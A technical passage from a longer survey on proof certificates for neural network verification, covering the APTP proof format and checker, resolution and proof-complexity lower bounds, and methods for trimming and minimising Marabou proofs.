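PICID gets its resolution proof from clause learning, but most leading verifiers use branch and bound and learn no clauses. A program can still extract a resolution refutation from the search tree of a finished branch-and-bound run. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) uses this fact to define a proof format that several verifiers can write. The files are short because they omit all the arithmetic, which the checker has to redo.

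### From search tree to refutation

Their example network has two inputs, four hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, y1 and y2. The property is y1 > y2 for x1 ∈ [−2, 2] and x2 ∈ [−1, 1]. The verifier alternates between computing bounds and splitting:

1. With no phases fixed, the bounds are inconclusive, so the verifier splits on neuron 4.
2. The branch ¬v4 contains no counterexample and becomes a leaf. The branch v4 is inconclusive, so the verifier splits it on neuron 2.
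3. The branch v4 ∧ ¬v2 becomes a leaf, and the verifier splits v4 ∧ v2 on neuron 1.
4. Both remaining branches become leaves, and the verifier returns unsat.

Each leaf claims that no counterexample has its activation pattern. The negation of that pattern is therefore a theory clause.

| Leaf | Theory clause | Total patterns excluded |
|---|---|---|
| ¬v4 | v4 | 8 |
| v4 ∧ ¬v2 | ¬v4 ∨ v2 | 4 |
| v4 ∧ v2 ∧ v1 | ¬v4 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ ¬v1 | 2 |
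| v4 ∧ v2 ∧ ¬v1 | ¬v4 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v1 | 2 |

The leaves exclude all 16 total patterns, although the search never split neuron 3. Resolving from the deepest leaves upwards gives the empty clause:

1. Resolving the last two clauses on v1 gives ¬v4 ∨ ¬v2.
2. Resolving this with ¬v4 ∨ v2 on v2 gives ¬v4.
3. Resolving ¬v4 with v4 gives the empty clause.

The same method works for any tree. Let C be the clause that negates every phase on the path to some node. If the verifier split this node on v, its children have the clauses C ∨ ¬v and C ∨ v, and resolving them on v gives C. The path to the root fixes no phases, so the root's clause is empty. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, so it needs L − 1 resolution steps. Even for 10,000 leaves, these steps take a computer almost no time, and nearly all the checking time is spent on the leaves.

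The resulting refutation is tree-shaped, meaning that each derived clause is used in exactly one later step. Conversely, reading a tree-shaped refutation backwards from the empty clause gives a search tree, with one split for each resolution step. This is why tree-shaped resolution is also called DLL resolution, as *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) notes. The initials refer to Davis, Logemann and Loveland, whose search procedure, published in 1962, split variables in this way and learned no clauses.

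### Four kinds of certificate

Troxell and colleagues sorted verifiers in 2026 by the mathematical object that each one builds as evidence.

| Certificate | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dual relaxation | multipliers that prove a bound over the whole input set, without any splits | CROWN, α-CROWN without branching |
| Partition search | a finite set of regions that covers the input set, with a bound on each | α,β-CROWN, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode |
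| SAT refutation | a proof that no choice of neuron phases is consistent with a violation | NeuralSAT, Marabou's DPLL(T) engine |
| Reachability | a set that contains every possible output, computed layer by layer | nnenum, NNV |

Several tools combine two kinds. For example, α,β-CROWN uses a dual relaxation on each region of a partition. Partition search and SAT refutation also overlap more than the table shows. If the regions come from splitting neurons, the partition is a refutation over activation literals, as in the four-neuron example. The main difference between NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN is that NeuralSAT can use a learned clause in many branches.

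"Certificate" here means an object inside the algorithm, and most of these tools do not save it. Duong and colleagues address this by saving only the part that neuron-splitting verifiers share.

### The APTP file and its checker

They call their format APTP, for activation pattern tree proof. A file declares the inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, restates the input condition and the negated output condition, then lists the leaves. For example, the leaf v4 ∧ ¬v2 is written as `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))`. The file contains no bounds or multipliers, and it omits the weights because the checker reads them from the network file.

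A verifier needs very few changes to write such a file, since it only has to add a branch's pattern to the list whenever it discards that branch. Duong and colleagues made these changes to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

Their program APTPchecker has to establish that the leaves cover every activation pattern and that no leaf contains a counterexample. It checks coverage by confirming that the leaves form a proper binary tree, in which every split has both branches. Without this check, a verifier could leave out the one branch with a counterexample. Coverage is also easy to confirm by hand. No two leaves of a tree overlap, and a leaf that fixes k neurons covers 1/2^k of all patterns, so the fractions must add up to 1. In the example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

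For each leaf, the checker builds a mixed-integer program. A neuron with input b between l and u, output f and phase s has these constraints:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ s·u, f ≤ b − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force f = 0 if s = 0 and f = b if s = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The leaf's pattern sets s for the neurons on its path. The checker then uses the solver Gurobi to check whether the program has a solution. The proof passes if every leaf's program is infeasible, and the checker returns "uncertified" if any has a solution.

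If s may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities gives f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle that CROWN methods use. If these relaxed constraints contradict each other, the leaf has a Farkas vector. Otherwise, the solver has to split more neurons by trying values of s.

Two optimisations reduce this work. One, neuron stabilisation, looks for neurons that stay in one phase over the entire input set. The checker goes through the network layer by layer, estimates each neuron's bounds, and solves small optimisation problems for neurons whose bounds still allow both phases. If it finds that a neuron is stable, it replaces that neuron's constraints with a single linear equation, so the solver has one fewer phase to decide.

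Pruning tries to refute several leaves at once. After refuting v4 ∧ v2 ∧ v1, the checker tests the parent branch v4 ∧ v2. If that is also infeasible, the checker can skip v4 ∧ v2 ∧ ¬v1 and move up to v4. If the property holds, every branch, including the root, is infeasible, because the program describes the network exactly. Given enough time, the checker could therefore refute the root without needing the tree. The tree serves only to divide that hard problem into easier ones, so the checker has to limit the effort it spends on pruning.

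### Results on 400 problems

The benchmark has eight convolutional networks with 320 to 3,920 neurons and eight fully connected ones with 64 to 3,072. Each network comes with 25 robustness properties, and all 400 queries are unsatisfiable. In the preprint of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, a problem counts as solved if all steps, from verification to checking, finish within 1,000 seconds.

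| Tools | Fully connected | Convolutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

This compares the verifiers as much as the checkers, because Marabou's checker can't start until Marabou has solved the problem. The conference version adds a fairer test, in which Duong and colleagues took 54 problems that Marabou had verified, extracted an APTP proof for each, and timed both checkers.

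| Checker | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

The conference slides swap the labels of the median and mean columns. This must be a mistake, because one run of 785 seconds is enough to put the mean of the 54 runs above 14 seconds.

On easy problems the checkers are about equally fast, but on hard ones APTPchecker is more than 20 times faster, even though it has to search while Marabou's checker only does arithmetic. Marabou's proofs contain a vector for every leaf and bound lemma, so they can become very long. APTPchecker also benefits from a highly optimised solver, pruning, and checking leaves in parallel, and the experiments ran on a 64-core machine. The published times do not show how much each of these contributes.

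The format also works across verifiers, although their proofs look quite different. Two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN verified between 337 and 400 of the problems, and APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of their proofs.

| Verifier | Sub-proofs per problem, mean | Median | Undecided neurons per sub-proof, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
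| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT produces smaller trees with harder leaves than α,β-CROWN does. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest settings while developing a network, then switching to settings that give proofs with easier leaves once all properties hold.

The last two columns show how much the files leave out. A balanced tree with 95 leaves fixes only six or seven neurons on each path, which leaves the solver with hundreds of undecided ones. The solver may not need to decide many of them, because the relaxed constraints can already be contradictory. The preprint does not report how often Gurobi had to split further, but it does report that the checker timed out on some problems with small trees because their leaves were too hard. Stabilisation, which targets this difficulty, increased the number of solved problems by 36%, pruning by 5%, and the two together by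 46%.

### Whether an APTP file is a proof

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of a proof system in the 1970s. For verification queries, it amounts to a checking algorithm with three properties:

- It never accepts a proof for a satisfiable query.
- It accepts at least one proof for every unsatisfiable query.
- Its running time is at most polynomial in the combined length of the query and the proof.

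Marabou's proof trees, as Isac and colleagues describe them, meet this definition. The checker goes through each Farkas vector once, doing one multiplication per nonzero coefficient, plus the additions.

APTP meets the first two conditions if the solver makes no errors, but it fails the third. A verifier could write a file with a single leaf that fixes no neurons. That leaf covers every activation pattern, so the file is a correct APTP proof of any unsatisfiable query, and the checker has to solve the original verification problem. Verification is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and few researchers believe that such a method exists. The preprint describes each leaf as "a simple LP" (linear program) in its correctness argument, but this is true only of leaves with no undecided neurons.

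An APTP leaf contains a set of phases G but omits the multipliers λ that Gokavarapu's certificates pair with G. If the relaxed constraints do not refute a leaf, no λ exists for it until someone splits more neurons.

SAT solvers have a milder version of the same trade-off. A DRAT checker must also search, as Philipp notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), but unit propagation sets each variable at most once, so the checker always finishes in polynomial time. DRAT is therefore a proof system in the strict sense, and the length of a proof limits how long it takes to check, while the length of an APTP file guarantees no similar limit.

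Isac and colleagues raise this objection in *PICID*, criticising some existing proofs for omitting many details and putting a computational burden on the checker. Compact proofs still have advantages. APTP avoids the difficult conversion of α,β-CROWN's bounds to multipliers, because the checker does not need a record of how the verifier refuted each leaf. The file stays the same whether the verifier uses cutting planes, optimised slopes or a future method. The leaves are also independent, so a checker can spread them over many processors.

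The omission also doesn't make it easier to pass off a false verdict. If a verifier wrongly discards a branch with a counterexample, that branch appears in the file as a leaf, its mixed-integer program has a solution, and a correct solver either finds that solution or runs out of time. The user does give up simplicity, because APTPchecker, which has about 800 lines of code, relies on Gurobi, a large closed-source program that calculates in floating point.

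A compact proof can also be expanded into a complete one later, just as a separate program can add hints to a DRAT proof. An equivalent tool for APTP would solve each leaf once, attach a Farkas vector where the relaxed constraints are contradictory, and split the other leaves further until each part has a vector. Mixed-integer solvers already split in this way, although their cutting planes and simplifications would need their own certificates. Such certificates can be checked with cake_vipr, which CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* page lists as a formally verified checker for results of mixed-integer linear programming. To use it on an APTP leaf, the solver would have to log its search in cake_vipr's input format.

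### Why some proofs must be long

Any complete proof format faces a limit from complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. The question "does this query have a solution?" is in NP because a counterexample certifies a "yes". The question "does the property hold?" is in coNP because the same counterexample certifies a "no".

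If some proof system had a polynomial-length proof, checkable in polynomial time, for every unsatisfiable query, then deciding whether a property holds would be in NP, because every "yes" answer would have a short certificate. Every problem in coNP reduces to this one, so NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues make this argument in their 2022 paper. Whether NP = coNP is an open question, and most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, every format with a polynomial-time checker has some family of unsatisfiable queries whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. APTP files can be short for all unsatisfiable queries only because the APTP checker may take exponential time.

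The argument concerns the worst case and is little help in predicting proof length for trained networks. In Marabou's proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, for example, the number of leaves was a tiny fraction of the number of total patterns.

For resolution alone, there are proven lower bounds that do not depend on whether NP equals coNP. The best-known one uses the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. An unsatisfiable formula encodes the opposite claim. It has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and its clauses require that every pigeon sits in some hole and that no two pigeons share one. For n = 10, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of this formula needs at least c^n clauses, for some constant c greater than 1. This bound applies even to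 the shortest refutation, so a solver that produces resolution refutations cannot beat it by making better decisions.

### What clause learning can save

In general resolution, a proof can derive a clause once and use it many times. *Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (2008) models a refutation as a graph and measures its size by the number of nodes. In a tree-shaped refutation, every node except the final one has exactly one outgoing edge, so using a clause again means deriving it again.

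A pyramid of neuron pairs shows how quickly the repetitions add up. For each pair u, let P_u be the clause x_u ∨ y_u, which says that at least one of its two neurons is active. The formula contains P_u for every pair in the bottom row. Every other pair v rests on two pairs u and w in the row below. Four clauses say that if one neuron of u and one neuron of w are active, then P_v holds:

¬x_u ∨ ¬x_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v

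¬y_u ∨ ¬x_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v

¬x_u ∨ ¬y_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v

¬y_u ∨ ¬y_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v

Finally, both neurons of the top pair are inactive, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Deriving P_v takes six resolution steps:

1. Resolving P_u with the first two clauses gives ¬x_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v, in two steps.
2. Resolving P_u with the other two gives ¬y_w ∨ x_v ∨ y_v, in two more.
3. Resolving P_w with both results gives P_v, in the last two.

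This uses P_u twice and P_w once. If the pyramid has ten rows above the bottom one, those rows contain 55 pairs, and general resolution needs 6 × 55 + 2 = 332 steps. A tree must derive P_u twice and P_w once at every level, so the number of steps roughly triples with each row and reaches 177,146.

A cleverer tree could be shorter than that one, but for some formulas no tree is short. According to the 2013 survey, Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved this in 2004 with formulas of the same type on other graphs. General resolution refutes these formulas in a number of steps proportional to the size n of the graph, while every tree needs a number exponential in n/log n. *The blue pebbling cost and the space in tree-like and negative Resolution* (2026) describes the known gaps in memory as much more modest, and cites formulas where a tree-shaped refutation must hold about log n times as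 many clauses in memory at once as a general one.

Clause learning can close the gap in length. According to *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011), a clause-learning run on n variables yields a resolution refutation at most n times as long as the run. Conversely, the paper shows that a variant of clause learning with unlimited restarts can follow any resolution refutation. To obtain the next clause of the refutation, the solver makes decisions that set all of that clause's literals to false. This produces a conflict with the two clauses it is derived from, which the solver already has. The solver then learns a clause from the conflict and restarts. Unlike ordinary solvers, this variant may make decisions that contradict unit propagation.

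This result assumes that the solver always makes the right decisions. Atserias and Müller proved in 2020 that it is NP-hard to find a resolution refutation whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Solvers may therefore fail to find a short proof even when one exists.

Neural network verifiers show the same effect on a family of networks from Troxell and colleagues. Each network contains P pairs of ReLU neurons. The inputs z1 and z2 of each pair add up to a positive constant 2γ, so the two neurons are never both inactive. The score of a pair is the larger of its two outputs. The score of the correct class is the smallest of the P pair scores, and every other class scores 0. The network computes a minimum as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so fixing the phase of this ReLU selects either a or b. A tree that branches on these ReLUs can therefore have P leaves, each selecting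 a different pair. At each leaf, a few multipliers prove that the selected score is at least (z1 + z2)/2 = γ, which contradicts the assumption that it is at most 0.

A refutation with only P leaves therefore exists. With a limit of 600 seconds per problem, PyRAT solved all 14 problems, but α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. NeuralSAT learns clauses and α,β-CROWN does not, so other parts of the verifiers must have mattered more on these networks than the possible savings from clause learning.

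An APTP file loses those savings even if the verifier had them, because the format cannot record learned clauses. If NeuralSAT closes a branch with a clause it learned elsewhere, the branch still appears as a leaf, and the checker has to refute it from the network's constraints.

### Why theory clauses change the count

The lower bounds for resolution count steps from a fixed list of clauses, but a verifier adds theory clauses during the search. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains that, for solvers with theories in general, the initial clauses usually do not imply the added ones, so proving an unsat verdict reduces to proving the theory clauses.

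A single theory clause can replace an exponentially long derivation. Suppose a query contains the pigeonhole principle as linear constraints. Each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, and each hole's variables add up to at most 1. With n = 10, adding the 11 pigeon constraints shows the sum of all variables is at least 11, and adding the 10 hole constraints shows it is at most 10. A Farkas vector with 21 multipliers, all equal to 1, proves the contradiction. The theory solver returns the empty clause, and the proof needs no resolution steps, so Haken's bound does not apply.

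The benefit depends on how the query states the problem. Haken's formula uses separate constraints to forbid each pair of pigeons from sharing a hole. Setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies the formula's constraints when they are written as linear inequalities, so no Farkas vector exists until the search splits some variables.

The gap between tree-shaped and general resolution proofs does not automatically carry over either, because a stronger theory solver may close a branch before any clause could be reused, but the gap probably does not disappear. The 2013 survey cites work by Bonet and colleagues on cutting-plane proofs, in which each line is a linear inequality instead of a clause. They found formulas that have short resolution proofs but only long tree-shaped cutting-plane proofs. Cutting-plane proofs differ from branch and bound with ReLU constraints, but the result suggests that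 arithmetic does not always make up for having to rederive the same fact in every branch.

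## Making proofs shorter

The lower bounds from complexity theory apply to the shortest possible proof, but verifiers usually produce much longer ones. Their logs include many search paths that contribute nothing to the final contradiction. In one set of experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, the average Marabou proof contained about 302,000 Farkas vectors, most of which were unnecessary, and Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries.

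### Trimming

The simplest method, trimming, deletes every step that the empty clause does not depend on. In the five-neuron example, the solver learned c5 from the clauses c1 to c4. Suppose the formula contains four more clauses:

c6: v1 ∨ v5

c7: ¬v5 ∨ v6

c8: ¬v5 ∨ ¬v6

c9: v2 ∨ v7

The formula is now unsatisfiable, and the solver's log might look like this:

| Line | Derived clause | Antecedents |
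|---|---|---|
| c5 | ¬v1 ∨ v5 | c4, c2, c3, c1 |
| c10 | v4 ∨ v7 | c9, c3 |
| c11 | v5 | c5, c6 |
| c12 | ¬v5 | c7, c8 |
| c13 | the empty clause | c11, c12 |

Trimming marks the empty clause and then goes through the log from the last line to the first, marking the antecedents of each marked line and deleting each unmarked line. One pass is enough because each line cites only earlier clauses. In the example, trimming marks c11 and c12 as antecedents of c13, then marks their antecedents c5, c6, c7 and c8. It deletes c10, which is unmarked, and later marks c1 to c4 as antecedents of c5. It also deletes c9 (v2 ∨ v7), which only c10 cited. The remaining original clauses form an unsat core.

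Trimming is this easy only when the log includes the antecedents. In *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) extended CaDiCaL to write LRAT proofs directly and built Lrat-Trim, a tool that trims and checks them. On recent competition problems, this took substantially less time than producing a DRAT or similar proof and converting it. The proof assistant Lean implements the same trimming algorithm.

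Trimming also works on proofs that mix logic and arithmetic. The Alethe proof that Isac and colleagues print for PICID's toy network has 17 steps, six of which concern neuron 2. Neither contradiction depends on that neuron's phase, so trimming removes the six steps and the neuron's ReLU assumption.

### Rearranging the resolution steps

Trimming leaves the remaining steps as the solver made them, although a different arrangement might need fewer steps. *Compression of Propositional Resolution Proofs via Partial Regularization* (Fontaine, Merz and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2011) points out that finding the shortest proof is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore look for particular kinds of redundancy that they can find quickly.

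One kind is a path through the proof that resolves on the same variable twice. Bar-Ilan, Fuhrmann and colleagues, in *Linear-time Reductions of Resolution Proofs* (2008), give an example that looks like this in activation literals:

1. Resolving v1 ∨ v2 ∨ v3 with ¬v2 ∨ v4 on v2 gives v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v4.
2. Resolving this with ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v5 on v1 gives ¬v2 ∨ v3 ∨ v4 ∨ v5.
3. Resolving this with v2 ∨ v6 on v2 gives v3 ∨ v4 ∨ v5 ∨ v6.

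Step 1 eliminates v2, step 2 brings it back, and step 3 eliminates it again. The variable that a step eliminates is called its pivot, and Recycle-Pivots removes the earlier of two steps with the same pivot. It replaces the result of step 1 with ¬v2 ∨ v4, because step 3 will remove the ¬v2 anyway. This clause does not contain v1, so step 2 is no longer needed either. The proof now needs only step 3 instead of all three steps, and step 3 gives v4 ∨ v6. This clause is stronger than the one step 3 gave before, so it can replace that clause in the rest of the proof.

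The replacement is safe only if every path from the changed clause to the end of the proof removes ¬v2. Otherwise ¬v2 could remain in the last clause, which must be empty. Recycle-Pivots avoids this by discarding its list of removable literals at any clause used more than once.

Bar-Ilan and colleagues' other method, Recycle-Units, applies a unit clause to steps that the solver made before learning it:

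1. Resolving v1 ∨ v3 with ¬v1 ∨ v2 ∨ v5 on v1 gives v2 ∨ v3 ∨ v5.
2. Resolving this with v1 ∨ ¬v2 on v2 gives v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5.
3. Resolving ¬v1 ∨ v4 with ¬v1 ∨ ¬v4 on v4 gives ¬v1.
4. Resolving the clauses from steps 2 and 3 on v1 gives v3 ∨ v5.

If the proof derives ¬v1 first, resolving ¬v1 with v1 ∨ v3 gives v3, which is stronger than v3 ∨ v5 and takes two steps instead of four. The derivation of ¬v1 must not itself use ¬v1, since that would make the proof circular.

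Fontaine and colleagues' LowerUnits works in the opposite direction and postpones unit clauses. Solvers apply a unit clause as soon as they have it, which is sensible during a search but can repeat the same resolution many times. Their example has four clauses: ¬v1, v1 ∨ v2, v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v3 and v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ ¬v3. The original proof takes six steps:

1. Resolving ¬v1 with v1 ∨ v2 gives v2.
2. Resolving v2 with v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v3 gives v1 ∨ v3.
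3. Resolving this with ¬v1 gives v3.
4. Resolving v2 with v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ ¬v3 gives v1 ∨ ¬v3.
5. Resolving this with ¬v1 gives ¬v3.
6. Resolving v3 with ¬v3 gives the empty clause.

The proof uses ¬v1 three times and v2 twice. LowerUnits takes both out, repairs what is left, and puts them back at the end, where each is needed only once:

1. Resolving v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v3 with v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ ¬v3 gives v1 ∨ ¬v2.
2. Resolving this with v1 ∨ v2 gives v1.
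3. Resolving this with ¬v1 gives the empty clause.

Step 2 uses v1 ∨ v2 instead of v2, because the derivation of v2 used ¬v1, which is no longer available at that point. This leaves an extra v1, so the unit ¬v1 has to come last to remove it.

The savings can grow with the size of the problem. Fontaine and colleagues describe a family of formulas for which eager use of unit clauses takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, while LowerUnits reduces the proof to n steps. For n = 100, this shortens the proof from 5,050 steps to 100. However, they note that modern solvers can find the short proof of these formulas themselves.

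They also improved Recycle-Pivots. When a clause is used more than once, the original method discards its list of literals that are removed later in the proof. Their version keeps the literals that are removed on every path to the end. In the six-step proof above, both paths from v2 to the end remove v1, so v1 ∨ v2 can replace v2 and the first step can be dropped. The original method leaves that proof unchanged because v2 is used twice.

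### Measured savings

Bar-Ilan and colleagues tested their methods on proofs from hardware verification at IBM, with about 11.8 million clauses in total. They compared these methods with a slower one by Zhang and Malik, which reruns the solver on only the starting clauses that the last proof used, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking.

| Method | Total time (seconds) | Starting clauses left | Clauses in the proof left |
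|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle-Units | 1,003 | 99% | 97% |
| Recycle-Pivots | 33 | 95% | 88% |
| both | 1,236 | 95% | 87% |
| repeated solving | 8,095 | 53% | 149% |

Recycle-Pivots achieves almost all of the reduction in under 3% of the two methods' combined running time. Repeated solving removes nearly half of the starting clauses but makes the proofs about 50% longer, so a proof that relies on fewer clauses is not necessarily shorter.

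Fontaine and colleagues tested their methods on 98 proofs from the solver veriT. Trimming cut the largest files from about 100 megabytes to about 20, and rearranging the steps then removed around another 20% from large proofs. Most of the large proofs took less than 10 seconds to process, and the slowest took 7.5 minutes. Longer proofs tended to contain more waste, possibly because the solver backtracks and restarts more often on hard problems.

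No published network verifier seems to use any of these methods. PICID, for example, translates CaDiCaL's resolution steps directly into Alethe.

Removing repeated pivots and postponing unit clauses would have no effect on branch-and-bound proofs if each leaf's clause negates its whole path. The search never splits the same neuron twice on one path, so no pivots repeat, and it uses each clause only once, so there is no reason to postpone a unit clause. Both techniques could shorten proofs with learned clauses, but removing 20% of the resolution steps does little to shrink a file that is mostly arithmetic certificates.

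The number of starting clauses probably matters more, because in a network proof these are the theory clauses. Removing one also removes its Farkas vector and any bound lemmas that nothing else uses. Repeated solving is therefore more attractive than it looks in the table. A verifier could give its finished list of theory clauses to an ordinary SAT solver, which needs no information about the network, and keep only the clauses that the new proof uses. The extra resolution steps would take little time to check.

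### Removing bound lemmas

More can be removed from the arithmetic part of a proof, because many of Marabou's bound lemmas aren't used to derive any contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, by Isac and colleagues, shows how to find these unnecessary lemmas. The method keeps the vectors at the leaves of the search tree, since no two leaves cover the same part of the search.

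Their example uses the same certificate as the PDCL example with the unnecessary literal v3. Three equations matter:

2f1 + b2 = 0

f1 − b3 = 0

f2 + 2f3 − y = 0

Each f is at least 0, b3 is at most 1, and the query requires y ≤ −1. Marabou derives two lemmas:

- Lemma A: since f1 ≥ 0, the first equation gives b2 ≤ 0. Neuron 2 is therefore inactive, and f2 ≤ 0.
- Lemma B: since y ≤ −1 and f2 ≥ 0, the third equation gives f3 ≤ −0.5, and the ReLU rules then give b3 ≤ 0.

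The certificate for the contradiction combines the second and third equations into

−f1 + b3 − 2f2 − 4f3 + 2y = 0

With b3 ≤ 0 and y ≤ −1, the left side is at most −2.

Dependency analysis is trimming applied to bounds. Like PDCL, it traces each bound in the combined equation back to its source, but it collects lemmas instead of decisions. In the example, f2 has a negative coefficient, so the certificate uses its lower bound, not the upper bound that lemma A gives. Lemma B does not use lemma A either, so lemma A is unnecessary and only lemma B remains.

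A certificate often proves more than it has to, and the next step uses this to remove more lemmas. Any total below zero is a contradiction, and the total here is −2. Without lemma B, the upper bound of b3 returns from 0 to 1, and the total rises to −1. In the paper's terms, lemma B has a contribution of −1. Since the total is still negative, we can remove lemma B as well, which reduces the proof to a single vector.

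For a certificate that depends on many lemmas, the procedure is greedy:

1. Compute the largest possible value Δ of the combined equation's left side.
2. For each lemma, multiply the size of its variable's coefficient by the amount that the lemma's bound improves on the original bound. This is how much the total would rise without the lemma.
3. Remove lemmas in order, smallest rise first, for as long as the total stays below zero.

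The rises simply add up, so starting with the smallest removes as many lemmas as possible from that certificate.

The total must stay strictly below zero, but the test in the published pseudocode also accepts zero. Suppose the combined equation is x − z = 0, with z ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1 given, and a lemma tightens the upper bound of x to 0. The left side is at most −1, and removing the lemma raises this maximum to 0. The published test allows the removal, although x = z = 1 now satisfies every constraint. A correct checker would reject the resulting certificate, so the mistake could make a valid proof invalid but could not cause such a checker to accept a false one.

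The vector behind a lemma has to prove a bound instead of a contradiction. Its slack is the difference between the bound it proves and the bound the lemma needs, and the procedure can use up all of this slack. If the lemma needs b ≤ 3, a vector that still proves exactly b ≤ 3 is enough.

Removing lemmas uses up the slack that protects a certificate against rounding errors, so it would be safer to stop while some slack remains.

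### From one vector to the whole proof

Using the shortest list of lemmas for each vector does not always give the shortest proof, because lemmas depend on other lemmas. Suppose a certificate has a total of −1 and depends on three lemmas, whose removal would raise the total by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The greedy procedure removes the two with the smallest rises and keeps the third. If the third lemma depends on 50 others, the proof has to keep 51 lemmas, whereas removing only the third would have left two.

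Several parts of a proof can also depend on the same lemma. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a vector with a slack of 1 depends on two lemmas, which contribute 0.5 and 0.6, and another part of the proof already needs the first. The greedy procedure starts by removing the first lemma from the list, which doesn't shorten the proof because the lemma is still needed elsewhere. The remaining slack of 0.5 is then too small to remove the second. If the procedure skips lemmas that the proof already needs, it can remove the second lemma instead, and the proof becomes shorter. All of the tested versions include this improvement.

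Isac and colleagues also tried a variant that considers lemmas with the most dependencies first. Its result is minimal for each vector, meaning no further lemma can be removed, but it may not be the smallest possible. Both versions keep the Farkas vector unchanged. A different vector for the same contradiction might need fewer lemmas, but the researchers leave that possibility to future work.

The analysis runs each time Marabou finishes a leaf, so it can save memory during the search. A lemma applies only in the part of the tree below the node where Marabou derived it. Once Marabou has finished that part, it can delete every lemma that no certificate there uses.

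### Results on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues measured a proof's size by its number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. They averaged the results over queries that every version solved. The last two columns compare the greedy version with ordinary Marabou.

| Benchmark | Vectors, original | After dependency analysis | After greedy removal | Change in verification time | Change in checking time |
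|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | +11% | −88% |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | +7% | −81% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | +24% | −84% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | −2% | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | +5% | −66% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | +2% | −84% |

Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction on every benchmark, from about 64% on MaxLeaky to 97% on ACAS Xu. On ACAS Xu, checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, a proportionally larger drop than in the number of vectors. The researchers suspect that the vectors in the remaining lemmas have fewer nonzero entries, which makes them faster to check.

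The variant that considers dependencies first gave almost the same proof sizes as the greedy version on five benchmarks. On CORA, a set of image-classification problems, it was worse, with 11,550 vectors against the greedy version's 8,820.

With CORA, finding and checking a proof took less time in total with dependency analysis alone than with greedy removal, even though greedy removal made the proof shorter. Finding an original proof took 1,278 seconds and checking it took 1,633, for a total of 2,911 seconds. Greedy removal reduced the total to 1,849 seconds, while dependency analysis alone reduced it to 1,719 because it did not add to the verification time. The greedy step is worthwhile in this case only if several people check the same proof or if storage is scarce.

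On ACAS Xu, the saving in memory mattered more than the saving in time. Each query had 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours.

| Version | Sat | Unsat | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with full proofs | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| greedy removal | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| most dependencies first | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

Dependency analysis eliminated all 57 memory failures and raised the number of solved unsat queries from 82 to 107. The two versions that produce shorter proofs nevertheless ran out of memory more often than dependency analysis alone, perhaps because they store more information about each lemma during the search. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SafeNLP, where each query had only 2 gigabytes of memory, the greedy version solved 219 unsat queries instead of 196, and on MaxLeaky it solved 162 instead of 163.

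PICID uses the same kind of minimisation, but running it in parallel partly offsets the benefit. On the ACAS Xu queries that all the tested tools solved, using several workers cut the average time for an unsat verdict from 226 seconds to 128, but raised the average checking time from 114 seconds to 288. Isac and colleagues suspect that the workers prove similar lemmas separately, and propose letting them share learned clauses along with their proofs.

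### Proving the property on a smaller network

All of these methods shorten a proof about the original network. The two-part proof that Elboher and colleagues propose could also save space, because the search runs on a smaller, abstract network.

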